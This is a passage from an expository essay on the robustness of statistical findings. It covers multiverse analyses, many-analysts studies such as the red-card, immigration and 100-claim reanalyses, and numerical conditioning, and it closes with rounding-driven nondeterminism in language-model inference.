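Okubo proposes drawing each rival account as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Software can then list, from each graph, every set of controls that identifies the total effect of the treatment. A valid set must block every non-causal path between treatment and outcome. It must also leave out any variable on a causal path from treatment to outcome, and anything that such a variable or the outcome causes. The researcher runs all the specifications once, then reports the valid ones separately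 for each graph. Del Giudice and Gangestad had earlier done this by hand for two graphs with six specifications each.

Okubo applied the method to hurricane names and job training, two cases that Muñoz and Young had analyzed in 2018, and to a new multiverse on the wages of unionized workers.

In the hurricane study, it was disputed whether to control for year and for damage. Year may be a confounder, because all the storms before 1979 had female names and deaths were falling over time. Adjusting for damage would be a mistake if people prepare less for storms with feminine names, because the damage would then be partly a consequence of the name. The possible answers to these two questions give four causal graphs. Only 2.8% of Okubo's 144 specifications were significant, and the robustness ratio was below 1 under every graph, so the finding is fragile whichever graph is right.

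The hurricane case also shows that a valid set of controls does not guarantee a sensible model. The count models that adjusted for damage in the full sample predicted between 3.9 and 41 times as many deaths as occurred, largely because of one very destructive storm.

The job-training multiverse compares 185 people who took part in a training program with 15,992 people from a general survey. The program was also part of a randomized experiment, which found that training raised annual earnings by $1,794, with a standard error of $633. Across all 256 combinations of eight controls, about half the estimates were positive and half negative, with an average of −$1,153. Most of this instability came from leaving out a good control. People tend to enter training when their earnings are low, and earlier earnings mattered under every account of the program that Okubo could find. Okubo then varied how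 the controls enter the model, bringing the total to 1,296 specifications. The 24 that were valid under at least one defensible graph averaged $967, and all 24 lay within the experiment's 95% interval, from $554 to $3,035.

**Union wages.** Okubo overturned a finding that the union wage premium, the extra pay people earn when a union contract sets their wages, was fragile in a 1982 sample of 595 heads of household. Across 768 specifications the average premium was about 8%, but one in five estimates was negative, and the robustness ratio was 1.05. The main dispute is whether occupation and industry are confounders or mediators. They are confounders if people's choice of work determines whether a union covers them, and mediators if union coverage changes which jobs people move into. Okubo drew six graphs that combine these possibilities with two views of marriage. Only 16 specifications were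 valid under at least one of them, and all 16 gave a positive and significant premium. The average for each graph was between 7% and 11%. The apparent fragility came from specifications with elementary omissions, such as adjusting for the type of job but not for schooling.

To measure how much the graphs disagree, Okubo splits the variance of the valid estimates into two parts:

total variance = average variance within graphs + variance of the graph averages

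In the 1982 sample, 95% of the variance lay between the graphs. The premium was about 10.8% if job type comes first and 7.4% if union coverage does, and running more specifications on the same data cannot show which order is right. The 95% figure needs caution because the graphs' averages also differ by chance. In a simulation where all the graphs had the same true value, the median share of variance between graphs was still 49%. Okubo therefore relies mainly on the size of the gap and its uncertainty.

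A second sample, of 534 workers in 1985, had the opposite problem. All 768 specifications gave positive, significant estimates, with an average premium of about 28%, so the finding looked very robust. But 96% of these specifications were not valid under any graph, and the graph averages were only 22% to 24% with the full sample.

The reversal for the 1982 sample depends on Okubo's list of graphs, and the disputed arrows are Okubo's own hypotheses, not mechanisms that earlier studies had established. Okubo also drew a seventh graph, in which a worker's earlier occupation affects union coverage and coverage then affects the later occupation. Under that graph, researchers cannot identify the premium from a survey that records occupation only once. Still, this uncertainty is not enough to restore the verdict of fragility, because the negative estimates came from models that no one in the dispute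 has reason to defend.

Sorting by graph also applies only to controls. According to Okubo, the sample and the measurement of the outcome caused more of the variation across the 3.6 billion specifications than the controls did. Researchers need other arguments to decide whether different samples or outcome measures are equivalent.

### Why specifications are not votes

It is tempting to read "half the specifications support the claim" as "the claim has a 50% chance of being true". To calculate that probability, one would need two numbers for each specification s, namely the probability that s is the right analysis and the probability that the claim is true if s is right. The probability of the claim would then be

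P(claim) = Σ P(s is right) × P(claim is true, if s is right).

Counting specifications treats them all as equally likely to be right, and treats each significant result as proof and each non-significant one as disproof. Neither assumption is reasonable. In the larger reading trial, a reader who knows that the confidence rating came after the test gives no weight to the eight specifications that use it. In the other eight, the estimated effect is more than five standard errors from zero, so the 50% is not a fair summary of the evidence.

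Jessica Hullman's blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?* describes equivalence as a flat prior over the analysis paths, which means considering every path equally plausible before seeing the results. A flat prior is hard to justify for models with different controls, because at most one account of how the data arose is true. Even with a flat prior, a non-significant result does not disprove an effect.

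The formula also assumes that the set contains the right analysis. Okubo tested what happens when it doesn't by adding a hidden variable that affected both treatment and outcome and appeared in none of the graphs. Under the graph that was otherwise correct, the average estimate was 0.20 too high and none of the intervals contained the true effect. Nothing in the multiverse revealed this error, because every specification left out the same variable. Step 3 of the original argument can therefore fail either because a wide spread comes from analyses that don't belong in the set or because a narrow spread comes from an error that all the analyses share.

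### Critique, persuasion and inference

How much equivalence matters depends on why someone runs a multiverse analysis. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman (a co-author of the 2016 paper that named the method) distinguish three purposes.

A multiverse can serve as a critique of a published study by showing what the researchers would have reported had they made other realistic choices. Steegen and colleagues took some of their options for the fertility study from the original team's other publications. For this purpose, the specifications don't have to be equally good or even share an estimand, so an analysis that adjusts for a collider belongs in the set if the researchers could plausibly have run it.

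Researchers also use multiverses to persuade, as Rohrer and colleagues did in a 2017 study of whether firstborn and later-born children differ in traits such as risk taking. For almost all the traits, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference, which makes it hard to argue that the team picked a convenient analysis. But a multiverse will not persuade readers who reject its list of specifications. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve on teenagers' technology use and found only a small association with well-being. Twenge and colleagues questioned some of the decisions behind it, ran their own curve on the same datasets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

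The most ambitious purpose is inference, using the multiverse to decide what is true. This requires the whole three-step argument, and *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* is most skeptical of this use. Hullman sees no reason why experts who can't agree on a single analysis should find it easier to agree on a set of them, and warns against using a multiverse to put off hard decisions about theory. The three authors still consider multiverse analysis a valuable tool, but urge researchers not to take it too seriously.

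Modrák's title makes a harsher charge, of "abdication of responsibility and manufacturing of doubt". The reading trial shows how someone could manufacture doubt. If the pupils had filled in three confidence questionnaires and the analysts treated each as another option, there would be 32 specifications, and the share of significant results would fall from 50% to 25%. With 19 questionnaires it would fall to 5%, even though the course would work just as well. Analysts can do this unintentionally. Okubo notes that some standard software runs every subset of the controls by default, including subsets that omit variables every causal account requires.

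This criticism does not apply to every multiverse analysis. Linde and colleagues report in *IPMAN* that Modrák's review of published multiverse analyses found that about a quarter focused on the estimates and paid little attention to the specifications behind them.

Defenders reply that the method is meant to show which choices matter. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde and colleagues argue that a multiverse should identify the conditions under which a finding holds, weakens or changes direction, rather than simply declare it wrong. They consider this framing less accusatory. They also want researchers to run multiverses, preferably preregistered, on their own studies, because this makes them reflect on their arbitrary choices and communicate uncertainty more openly. Ganslmeier and Vlandas defended their 3.6 billion specifications in similar terms, although their original conclusion relied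 on counting significant results.

This is a good defense, but it means giving up the claim that the spread measures uncertainty. If the aim is to find influential choices, the number of specifications on each side no longer matters. In the larger reading trial, the analysts would see at once that adjusting for confidence causes nearly all the spread. To learn whether the adjustment is right, someone would still have to ask the schools when the pupils filled in the questionnaire. Linde and colleagues concede that their own decision trees cannot show whether a choice is defensible or invalid.

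## Studies in which many analysts answer one question

In a many-analysts study, the organizers give the same data and the same hypothesis to independent analysts, who each decide how to run the test. The study doesn't need the list of choices that somebody has to write for a multiverse analysis and that critics can always dispute. *Quantitative Social Research*, a web page from LMU Munich's sociology department, points out that one or a few authors then no longer define which decisions count as defensible.

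### Sampling the choices that analysts make

Suppose the school sends its reading scores to 20 statisticians. The multiverse counted each of its twelve specifications once, but the statisticians will not choose them equally often. Perhaps 15 of them keep every pupil, count unanswered questions as wrong and adjust for the earlier test, and so report a lead of 3.3 points with a p-value of 0.10, while nobody uses the combination that gave 5.0 points. One statistician may do something the school never listed, such as allowing for pupils in the same classroom sharing a teacher.

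A many-analyst study samples the results analysts do report, whereas a multiverse shows those they could have reported. The frequency of a result therefore indicates how likely another analyst is to report it, which it doesn't in a multiverse. If 15 of 20 statisticians report 3.3 points, another one from the same pool would probably report it too. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* describes this as answering what might have happened if another investigator had analyzed the same data. The frequency is still not the probability that the finding is true, because all the analysts could be making the same mistake.

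With this realism, the organizers have less control over how the analyses differ. In the school's multiverse, six pairs of specifications differed only in how they treated unanswered questions, so the influence of that choice was easy to measure. Two statisticians' analyses usually differ in several ways at once. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* notes that the spread of analysts' results combines uncertainty about data processing, models and methods.

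### Twenty-nine teams and one set of red cards

In the best-known example, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams with 61 analysts whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. A player who is shown a red card must leave the game. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had played under during their careers. Two people rated the players' skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale. Each team submitted a plan, received comments from about five other teams that had not seen its results, and could then revise its analysis.

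The organizers converted every result to an odds ratio. The odds of a red card are the probability of getting one divided by the probability of not getting one. The median odds ratio was 1.31, meaning the odds were 31% higher for players with the darkest rating than for those with the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant negative one. Together the teams used 21 different combinations of covariates.

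The range from 0.89 to 2.93 overstates the disagreement, because the middle half of the estimates lay between about 1.2 and 1.4. The highest estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so it was not significant, while another team reported a significant effect with an odds ratio of only 1.03. One of the teams at the median had an interval from 1.10 to 1.56, which contains roughly three quarters of the 29 estimates. Every team had the same data, so these differences are not sampling error, but most are no larger than the uncertainty a single team would have reported.

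When the teams compared results, they also found an analytic choice that an outsider might have missed. One team's leader noticed that adjusting for a player's league and club might explain why some teams had found nothing. The dataset recorded each player's club only at the time of data collection, although the red cards came from whole careers. The organizers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without them, and let each team choose its final version. This probably improved the analyses, but it also means the 29 final results were not fully independent.

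Silberzahn and colleagues checked whether teams had found what they expected. Team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data were only weakly correlated with their final estimates (a rank correlation of 0.14), but their beliefs at the time of the final report were more strongly correlated with them (0.43). This pattern fits people changing their minds in response to results better than it fits confirmation bias. With only 29 teams, though, the first correlation could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.49, so a moderate influence of prior belief remains possible.

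### Brain scans, financial trades and immigration

Researchers have to clean and align brain scans before they can test anything, which leaves them many choices. In 2020 Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave one imaging dataset to 70 teams, who tested the same nine hypotheses. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, no two teams prepared the images the same way, which affected their results and conclusions. Like the two analysts of the reading course, teams could disagree about a hypothesis even when their intermediate results (maps of brain activity) were very similar.

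Menkveld and colleagues (2024) gave the same financial trading data to 164 teams and proposed the term "nonstandard error" for how much an estimate varies because different researchers produce it. A standard error, by comparison, measures how much an estimate would vary across random samples. For the reading course, the standard deviation across the twelve specifications is a rough counterpart to a nonstandard error, at 0.95 points compared with an average standard error of 2.15. However, that spread comes from a list of options rather than a group of researchers. The finance teams' nonstandard errors were sizeable, but they shrank when the teams received feedback from peers and revised their work. This convergence is good if the feedback corrects mistakes, but teams can also converge by adopting whatever choice is popular.

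Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, tried to find out where the dispersion comes from. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams received survey data from 31 countries, with six questions about what governments should provide, and two measures of immigration: the share of immigrants in a country and the change in that share. The teams had to submit their plans before running any models. Members of every team that finished became co-authors whatever they found, which removed the usual reward for a significant result.

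Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates. A little more than half did not differ significantly from zero, a quarter were significantly negative (as the hypothesis predicts), and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for the two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged it untestable with these data in 12.

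Breznau and colleagues then recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams shared, such as the choice of survey question and software, and used them to predict the teams' estimates. The research design explained 2.6% of the variance and the researchers' characteristics at most 1.2%. Overall, 95.2% remained unexplained. By comparison, 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variance in a simulated multiverse of 2,304 models.

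Every estimate followed from the analysts' decisions, and the same code would generally reproduce it, so the unexplained part is not random. The low figure means that the recorded decisions, mostly considered separately, did not predict where a result would fall. Rewolinski and colleagues found the same weakness in regressions fitted to ordinary multiverses, where choices interact. Breznau and colleagues also searched for interactions, with little success, but their 87 team-level cases were too few to estimate many combinations at once.

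### One hundred claims drawn at random

In all these projects, the organizers picked the question. A skeptic could object that people who want to demonstrate disagreement will pick a question on which experts disagree and a messy dataset that allows many analyses. The results would then show how much analysts can disagree in a bad case, but reveal little about an ordinary published finding.

The psychologists Balazs Aczel and Barnabas Szaszi and their colleagues answered this charge in their 2026 *Nature* study by choosing claims at random. They started with a stratified random sample of 600 articles published in 62 social science journals between 2009 and 2018, and ended with 100 studies and one claim from each. Because the draw was random, expectations of disagreement didn't affect which claims were included. The share of fragile claims in the sample therefore estimates the share in the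 literature it came from, with a margin of error of at most ten percentage points for a sample of 100.

That literature covers only part of social science. The team excluded articles whose data they could not obtain or whose published result they could not reproduce with the original method, as well as claims too ambiguous to link to a single test. These exclusions may well make the literature look more robust than it is, since a careless analysis is harder to reproduce.

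At least five analysts worked independently on each claim, with access to the data and the original article. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses. Each analyst had two tasks. In the first, they could run as many analyses as they liked but had to reach one conclusion about the claim. In the second, they had to produce a single statistic that the organizers could compare with one in the article, and they sometimes received instructions about which data or measure to use.

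The organizers converted the statistics to Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in standard deviations, and counted two results as the same if they differed by no more than 0.05.

| | Experimental studies | Observational studies | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalyses with an effect size within 0.05 of the original | 44% | 28% | 34% |
| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 82% | 69% | 74% |
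| Claims that every reanalyst confirmed | 47% | 27% | 34% |

(That 34% appears twice in the last column is a coincidence.)

The standard in the first row is so strict that even the two original analysts of the reading course disagree, with effect sizes of roughly 0.5 and 0.4, although their confidence intervals were nearly the same. With a tolerance of 0.20, the share of matching effect sizes rises from 34% to 57%. Some of the mismatches may also come from the conversion to Cohen's d, which relies on assumptions that do not suit every analysis.

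Of the reanalyses, 74% agreed with the original, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. When analysts disagreed, it was usually about whether the evidence was strong enough to show an effect, rather than about the effect's direction.

The disagreement was also spread unevenly over the claims. If each reanalysis had a 74% chance of confirming the original, independently of the others, all five reanalysts would have confirmed about 22 of the 100 claims, but they unanimously confirmed 34. Some claims therefore hold up under almost any analysis an expert would choose, while others divide the experts. More than half of the reanalysts agreed with the original on 80 of the claims, so the same data look much better by a majority standard than by a unanimous one.

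Experiments did better than observational studies on every measure. A likely reason is that random assignment removes the need to argue about confounders, and experiments often have fewer variables to choose from. Even so, in more than half of the experiments, at least one reanalyst failed to confirm the claim.

The reanalysts tended to find smaller effects than the original authors, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43. Aczel and colleagues say that the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both. Selection could produce the same pattern even if no individual researcher was biased. The project took only claims based on statistically significant results, and an analysis that reaches significance tends to have a larger estimate than the alternatives that nobody ran.

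Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to reduce this gap but do little about the dispersion. An analyst who registers one path in advance can't switch to a more flattering one later, but registration doesn't make that path better than other defensible ones. Studies with many participants were about as sensitive to the analyst's choices as small ones, as one would expect from Leamer's distinction between sampling and misspecification uncertainty.

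Analysts who had read the original article may have raised the agreement figures by following its method, or lowered them by looking for something new to say. Five analysts are also too few to show the full range of reasonable results, since a sixth might have failed to confirm a claim that the other five confirmed.

### Vague questions

Analysts who answer different questions will get different answers even if they all do their work perfectly. Auspurg and a fellow sociologist, Josef Brüderl, argued in 2021 that this was the main reason results varied in the red-card study. They found at least four interpretations of the question in the teams' reports. Some teams only compared how often dark-skinned and light-skinned players received red cards. Most asked about discrimination, meaning whether referees treat dark-skinned and light-skinned players differently when the players are alike in position,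 age and other relevant respects. Others looked for the set of variables that best predicted red cards, and a few tried unorthodox methods to widen the range of findings.

These questions call for different controls. An analysis of discrimination should adjust for a player's position, since defenders commit more fouls, but a plain comparison of the two groups should not. Six of the 29 teams adjusted for the number of goals a player had scored. Auspurg and Brüderl consider this a mistake in a study of discrimination, because a player who is sent off has less time to score. Goals are then partly a consequence of red cards, much as the pupils' confidence was partly a consequence of their test scores.

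Auspurg and Brüderl then chose the question about discrimination and ran a multiverse analysis of 486 specifications on the same data. The second row of the table below follows from Silberzahn and colleagues' published estimates.

| Set of results | Median odds ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 teams | 1.31 | 0.45 |
| 27 teams, without the two highest estimates | 1.31 | 0.18 |
| 10 teams that clearly asked about discrimination | 1.33 | 0.10 |
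| Multiverse of 486 specifications | 1.28 | 0.06 |

The drop from 0.45 to 0.06 supports the objection less than it appears to, because two extreme and very imprecise estimates account for most of the 0.45. Auspurg and Brüderl also wrote the list of specifications themselves, so the 0.06 has the weakness that a many-analysts study avoids. The third row is a fairer test because it covers real analysts who clearly shared a question. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10, a little over half of the 0.18 for the teams without the two outliers. Vagueness in the question seems to have caused a good part of the disagreement about the size of the effect, although the third row covers only ten teams, which may not resemble the teams whose question was harder to identify.

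Fixing the question narrowed the range of estimates but barely changed the share that were statistically significant, which was 68% of the 486 specifications, compared with 69% of the teams in the original study. The narrow range also did not show that referees discriminate. Auspurg and Brüderl thought that an unrecorded difference between players, such as the exact minutes they spent on the field, could easily explain the effect away.

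The objection matters most when people treat variation in results as a measure of uncertainty. *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science* describes the key idea of the design as being that more variation means more uncertainty and less credibility for any single finding. As in a multiverse, that inference fails if the analyses have different estimands. In *Many analyses*, the blogger tpmorris makes a similar point about sensitivity analyses, which should target the same estimand, be able to give different answers, and leave some doubt about which answer to prefer. Many-analysts studies do not necessarily meet the first and third conditions.

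The immigration study is open to the same criticism. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that it tested several hypotheses at once, because immigration could affect support for public health care without affecting support for public housing. Most estimates were also close to zero, which agrees with the earlier study whose data and hypothesis the teams reused. Much of the variation was between models from the same team.

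Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, attribute 11.2% of the variance in the headline result to differences between teams. The rest was within teams, so a careful reader of a single team's full results could have seen much of it. Breznau and Rinke argue that the share between teams is not trivial, because the teams drew opposite conclusions and readers usually remember a study by its conclusion. They have a point, but those conclusions depended on more than the estimates. The percentage of a team's results that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in the conclusions, so researchers also differed in how they read similar numbers.

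The random sample of 100 claims partly tests the objection. Aczel and colleagues had removed the most ambiguous claims, and in the second task they specified the data or the measure wherever the article contained several analyses of the same claim. Even then, only 34% of effect sizes matched. But the analysts still had to choose the model, and a choice of controls can change the estimand. The claims were also conceptual. One was that earlier violent conflict increases the salience of a proliferation threat, and an analyst has to decide what counts as salience before calculating anything. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test how much of the disagreement came from such ambiguity.

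### Weak analyses

Some analysts may also have done poor work. In the immigration study, several results changed after the organizers found coding mistakes or models the team had not intended. But if poor work caused most of the dispersion, better analysts should agree more with each other. The finance study found some sign of this, with smaller nonstandard errors for work that was easier to reproduce or that peers rated more highly. The studies of red cards, immigration and the 100 claims found no such pattern.

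Silberzahn and colleagues divided the teams by qualifications. The nine most qualified teams had a median odds ratio of 1.39 and the others 1.30, but the estimates were equally dispersed within each group. Peer ratings of the analysis plans also did not predict how widely the results varied. In the immigration study, neither expertise in methods nor knowledge of the topic was significantly associated with the results. Aczel and colleagues found no trend with self-rated expertise, though most of their analysts rated themselves near the top of the scale, which makes a trend hard to detect.

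Aczel and colleagues also asked other researchers to evaluate some of the reanalyses. Of the 74 that the evaluators unanimously rated acceptable and of high quality, 73% reached the original conclusion, compared with 84% of the 25 they rated acceptable and of medium quality. Chance could easily produce that difference in groups this small, but the result doesn't support the idea that good analysts converge on the published answer.

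Peer ratings are limited evidence, however, because the evaluators read descriptions of the analyses and did not check the code. The evaluators also came from the same research community as the analysts, so they might approve a bad control that the community routinely uses. The ratings make it unlikely that a few obviously incompetent analysts caused most of the dispersion, but they can't rule out errors that most experts would overlook.

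Weak analyses probably explain some of the dispersion, but the evidence that vagueness contributes is stronger. Nobody yet knows how much of the disagreement across social science comes from vagueness, and Breznau and Rinke wrote in 2023 that the evidence needed to tell was missing. An experiment could measure this by giving half the analysts a hypothesis in words and the other half an exact estimand, for many hypotheses, and comparing the dispersion. It would need many analysts. Aczel and colleagues stopped at about five per claim because they judged 500 to be the most they could manage. This limit matters less to researchers who now run the same designs with AI analysts.

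## Numerical conditioning and rounding error in language models

When analysts disagree, the cause may be a vague question or a weak analysis, and it is hard to tell which from a many-analysts study. Numerical analysts face a similar difficulty when a computer returns a badly wrong number. Either the problem is so sensitive that tiny errors in the data greatly change the solution, or the method added large errors of its own. They can usually tell which, because they measure the problem's sensitivity and the method's error separately.

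### Two lines that almost coincide

Take two equations:

x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1, since subtracting the first from the second gives 0.0001y = 0.0001. If the 2.0001 becomes 2.0002, the subtraction gives 0.0001y = 0.0002, and the solution becomes x = 0, y = 2. On a graph, each equation is a straight line, and the solution is where the lines cross. These two lines are almost parallel, so shifting one slightly moves the crossing point a long way.

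The condition number measures this sensitivity. The numerical analyst Nicholas Higham defines it in *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020) as the largest factor by which a problem can magnify a very small relative change in its data. If the size of a list of numbers is its largest entry, the change from 2.0001 to 2.0002 altered the right-hand sides by 0.005% and the solution by 100%, a magnification of about 20,000. Other changes do more damage. Lowering the first right-hand side to 1.9999 as well gives x = −1.0001 and y = 3, a magnification of about 40,000, which is the maximum. The general formula for a system of linear equations gives the same figure:

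κ(A) = ‖A‖ × ‖A⁻¹‖

A is the table of coefficients on the left-hand side, A⁻¹ is its inverse, and the bars mean the largest row total, ignoring minus signs. In the example, ‖A‖ is 2.0001 and ‖A⁻¹‖ is 20,001. According to the lecture notes *Condition Number*, accuracy drops by about one digit for each factor of ten in the condition number, so this system loses between four and five digits.

Suppose a program returns x = 0, y = 2 for the original equations. The forward error is the relative distance between this answer and the true solution, here 100%. The backward error is the smallest relative change to the data that would make the answer exactly right. If only the right-hand sides count as data, it is 0.005%, because the answer is exactly right for 2.0002. *What Is Backward Error?* (2020), also by Higham, links the two with a rule of thumb:

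forward error ≲ condition number × backward error

In the example, the right-hand side of the rule is 40,000 × 0.005%, or 200%, and the forward error of 100% is within that limit.

Anyone can check the backward error by substituting the answer into the equations, without knowing the true solution. With x = 0 and y = 2, the left-hand sides come to 2 and 2.0002, almost exactly what the equations require. If the figure 2.0001 came from a measurement accurate only to 0.0001, no program could be expected to do better.

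### An easy problem and a bad method

A second pair of equations looks more alarming but is harmless:

0.0001x + y = 1
x + y = 2

The condition number is about 4, and the solution is very close to x = 1, y = 1. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits at each step. One method multiplies the first equation by 10,000 and subtracts it from the second, which leaves −9,999y = −9,998. Both −9,999 and −9,998 round to −10,000, so y = 1. Putting y = 1 into the first equation gives 0.0001x = 0, so x = 0.

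The forward error is again 100%, but this time the method causes it. With x = 0 and y = 1, both left-hand sides equal 1, although the second should be 2. The data would have to change by 50% to make this answer right. A better method multiplies the second equation by 0.0001 and subtracts it from the first. That leaves 0.9999y = 0.9998. On the same three-digit computer, this rounds to y = 1, and the second equation then gives x = 1, which is the right answer.

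In *What is Numerical Stability?* (2020), Higham calls an algorithm backward stable if it always produces a small backward error. Stability in this sense belongs to the algorithm, whereas the condition number belongs to the problem and its data. (This is not the sense in which an answer or a claim is stable.)

The two diagnoses have different remedies. If the algorithm is unstable, the remedy is to replace it. If the problem is ill-conditioned, meaning that its condition number is large, a better algorithm won't make up for inexact data. According to the lecture notes *Conditioning of a linear system*, we can control only the backward error. The remedy is then to measure 2.0001 more accurately, to find another equation whose line crosses the first at a wide angle, or to ask for a less sensitive quantity. In the first system, x + y equals 2 both before and after the change to 2.0002, so the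 change doesn't affect anyone who needs only the sum. Similarly, it was safer to ask how large the lead in the reading course was than whether the p-value was below 0.05.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model often produces different text from the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero, when it picks the highest-scoring token at every step. Rounding is part of the reason. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The result depends on the order of the additions, and a language model performs an enormous number of them for each token.

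*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that parallel processing on graphics processors (GPUs) isn't the main reason the order changes between two identical requests. Many people blame it because a GPU's many cores work at the same time and may finish in any order, but repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

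The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how busy it is. It handles requests in batches, which are larger when more people are using it. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. The same request therefore gets slightly different rounding at busy and quiet times. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a way to make outputs repeatable, gives the same explanation. Software is batch-invariant if the result for a request doesn't depend on the size of the batch.

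Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct. After the team replaced the relevant GPU programs with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers were identical.

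The fix reduced speed. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the better of two batch-invariant versions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a large Chinese model, later described batch-invariant programs with minimal loss of speed. *Detent* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, now both have batch-invariant modes. *LLM-42* instead generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them with a fixed order of additions, and goes back whenever the two results differ.

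None of this helps if a user can't set the temperature to zero, as is now often the case. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language models on a graduate economics exam and reports this problem with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. OpenAI's interface returned an error when a request for such a model specified a temperature, and DeepSeek's accepted the setting but ignored it.

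### Different texts and different scores

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much rounding affects test results. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 hardware set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. They also compared three number formats. BF16 and FP16 use 16 bits per number and keep about two and three significant decimal digits. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps about seven. (Both 16-bit formats round 1.0001 to 1, which would turn the two nearly parallel lines above into the same line.)

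The widely quoted result that accuracy varied by up to 9% comes from one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The table shows that model's results on AIME'24 and on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Number format | MATH500 problems with differing texts | Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 | Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 |
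|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 99.6% | 1.0 points | 9.2 points |
| FP16 | 86.0% | 1.1 points | 5.7 points |
| FP32 | 5.8% | 0.1 points | 0 |

The 9% is a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups, so some pairs differed by more. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On the larger test, the standard deviation was about 1 point, even though nearly every text differed. The other three models varied by 2 to 5 points on AIME'24 in BF16. Rounding therefore usually changes a test score by less than the worst case, but the worst case is a good reason not to rank models by a single run on 30 problems.

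An average score can also hide changes in individual answers, because a problem that goes from right to wrong cancels one that goes the other way. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters in both BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different texts. For Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school arithmetic problems, the final answer switched between right and wrong on 19% of prompts. This matters much more than a change of wording, though the team left out the chat format these models normally use, which may have made their answers less reliable. On programming tasks, the same model wrote identical code only 26.2% of the time, but the two versions either both passed or both failed the tests 97.6% of the time.

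Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three types of GPU. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced text that differed between at least two of the GPUs. A method from Yuan and colleagues, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32, reduced this to at most about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues then fixed the order of additions in the largest calculations, and the text still differed on only one problem, where two tokens were exactly tied on one of the GPUs.

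### Near-ties between tokens

Rounding changes the text only if it changes which token has the highest score. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another set-up, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the rest of the two texts can differ greatly, as they can after a different random draw.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared batch sizes of 1 and 32 on a half-billion-parameter model and found such flips at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. The top two scores were less than 0.05 apart at all 62 of these steps, but at only 4.3% of steps overall. If flips occurred independently at this rate, a text of 100 tokens would change about 17% of the time and a text of 1,000 tokens about 85%. This helps explain why long chains of reasoning almost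 always diverge.

More precise arithmetic makes flips rarer but never rules them out, because some near-ties always remain. Cooper and colleagues found that about 1% of token positions have a gap below 0.1 and about 1 in 10,000 have a gap below 0.001, so making the rounding error ten times smaller removes about nine in ten flips. Removing all flips requires arithmetic that is exactly the same every time.

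Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, applied the idea of a condition number to language models directly. A model first converts a prompt into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and passes them through many layers of calculation. The team nudged the embedding x by a tiny distance ε in one direction v and measured how far the output f of the last layer moved, just before the model turns it into token scores:

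directional condition number ≈ ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

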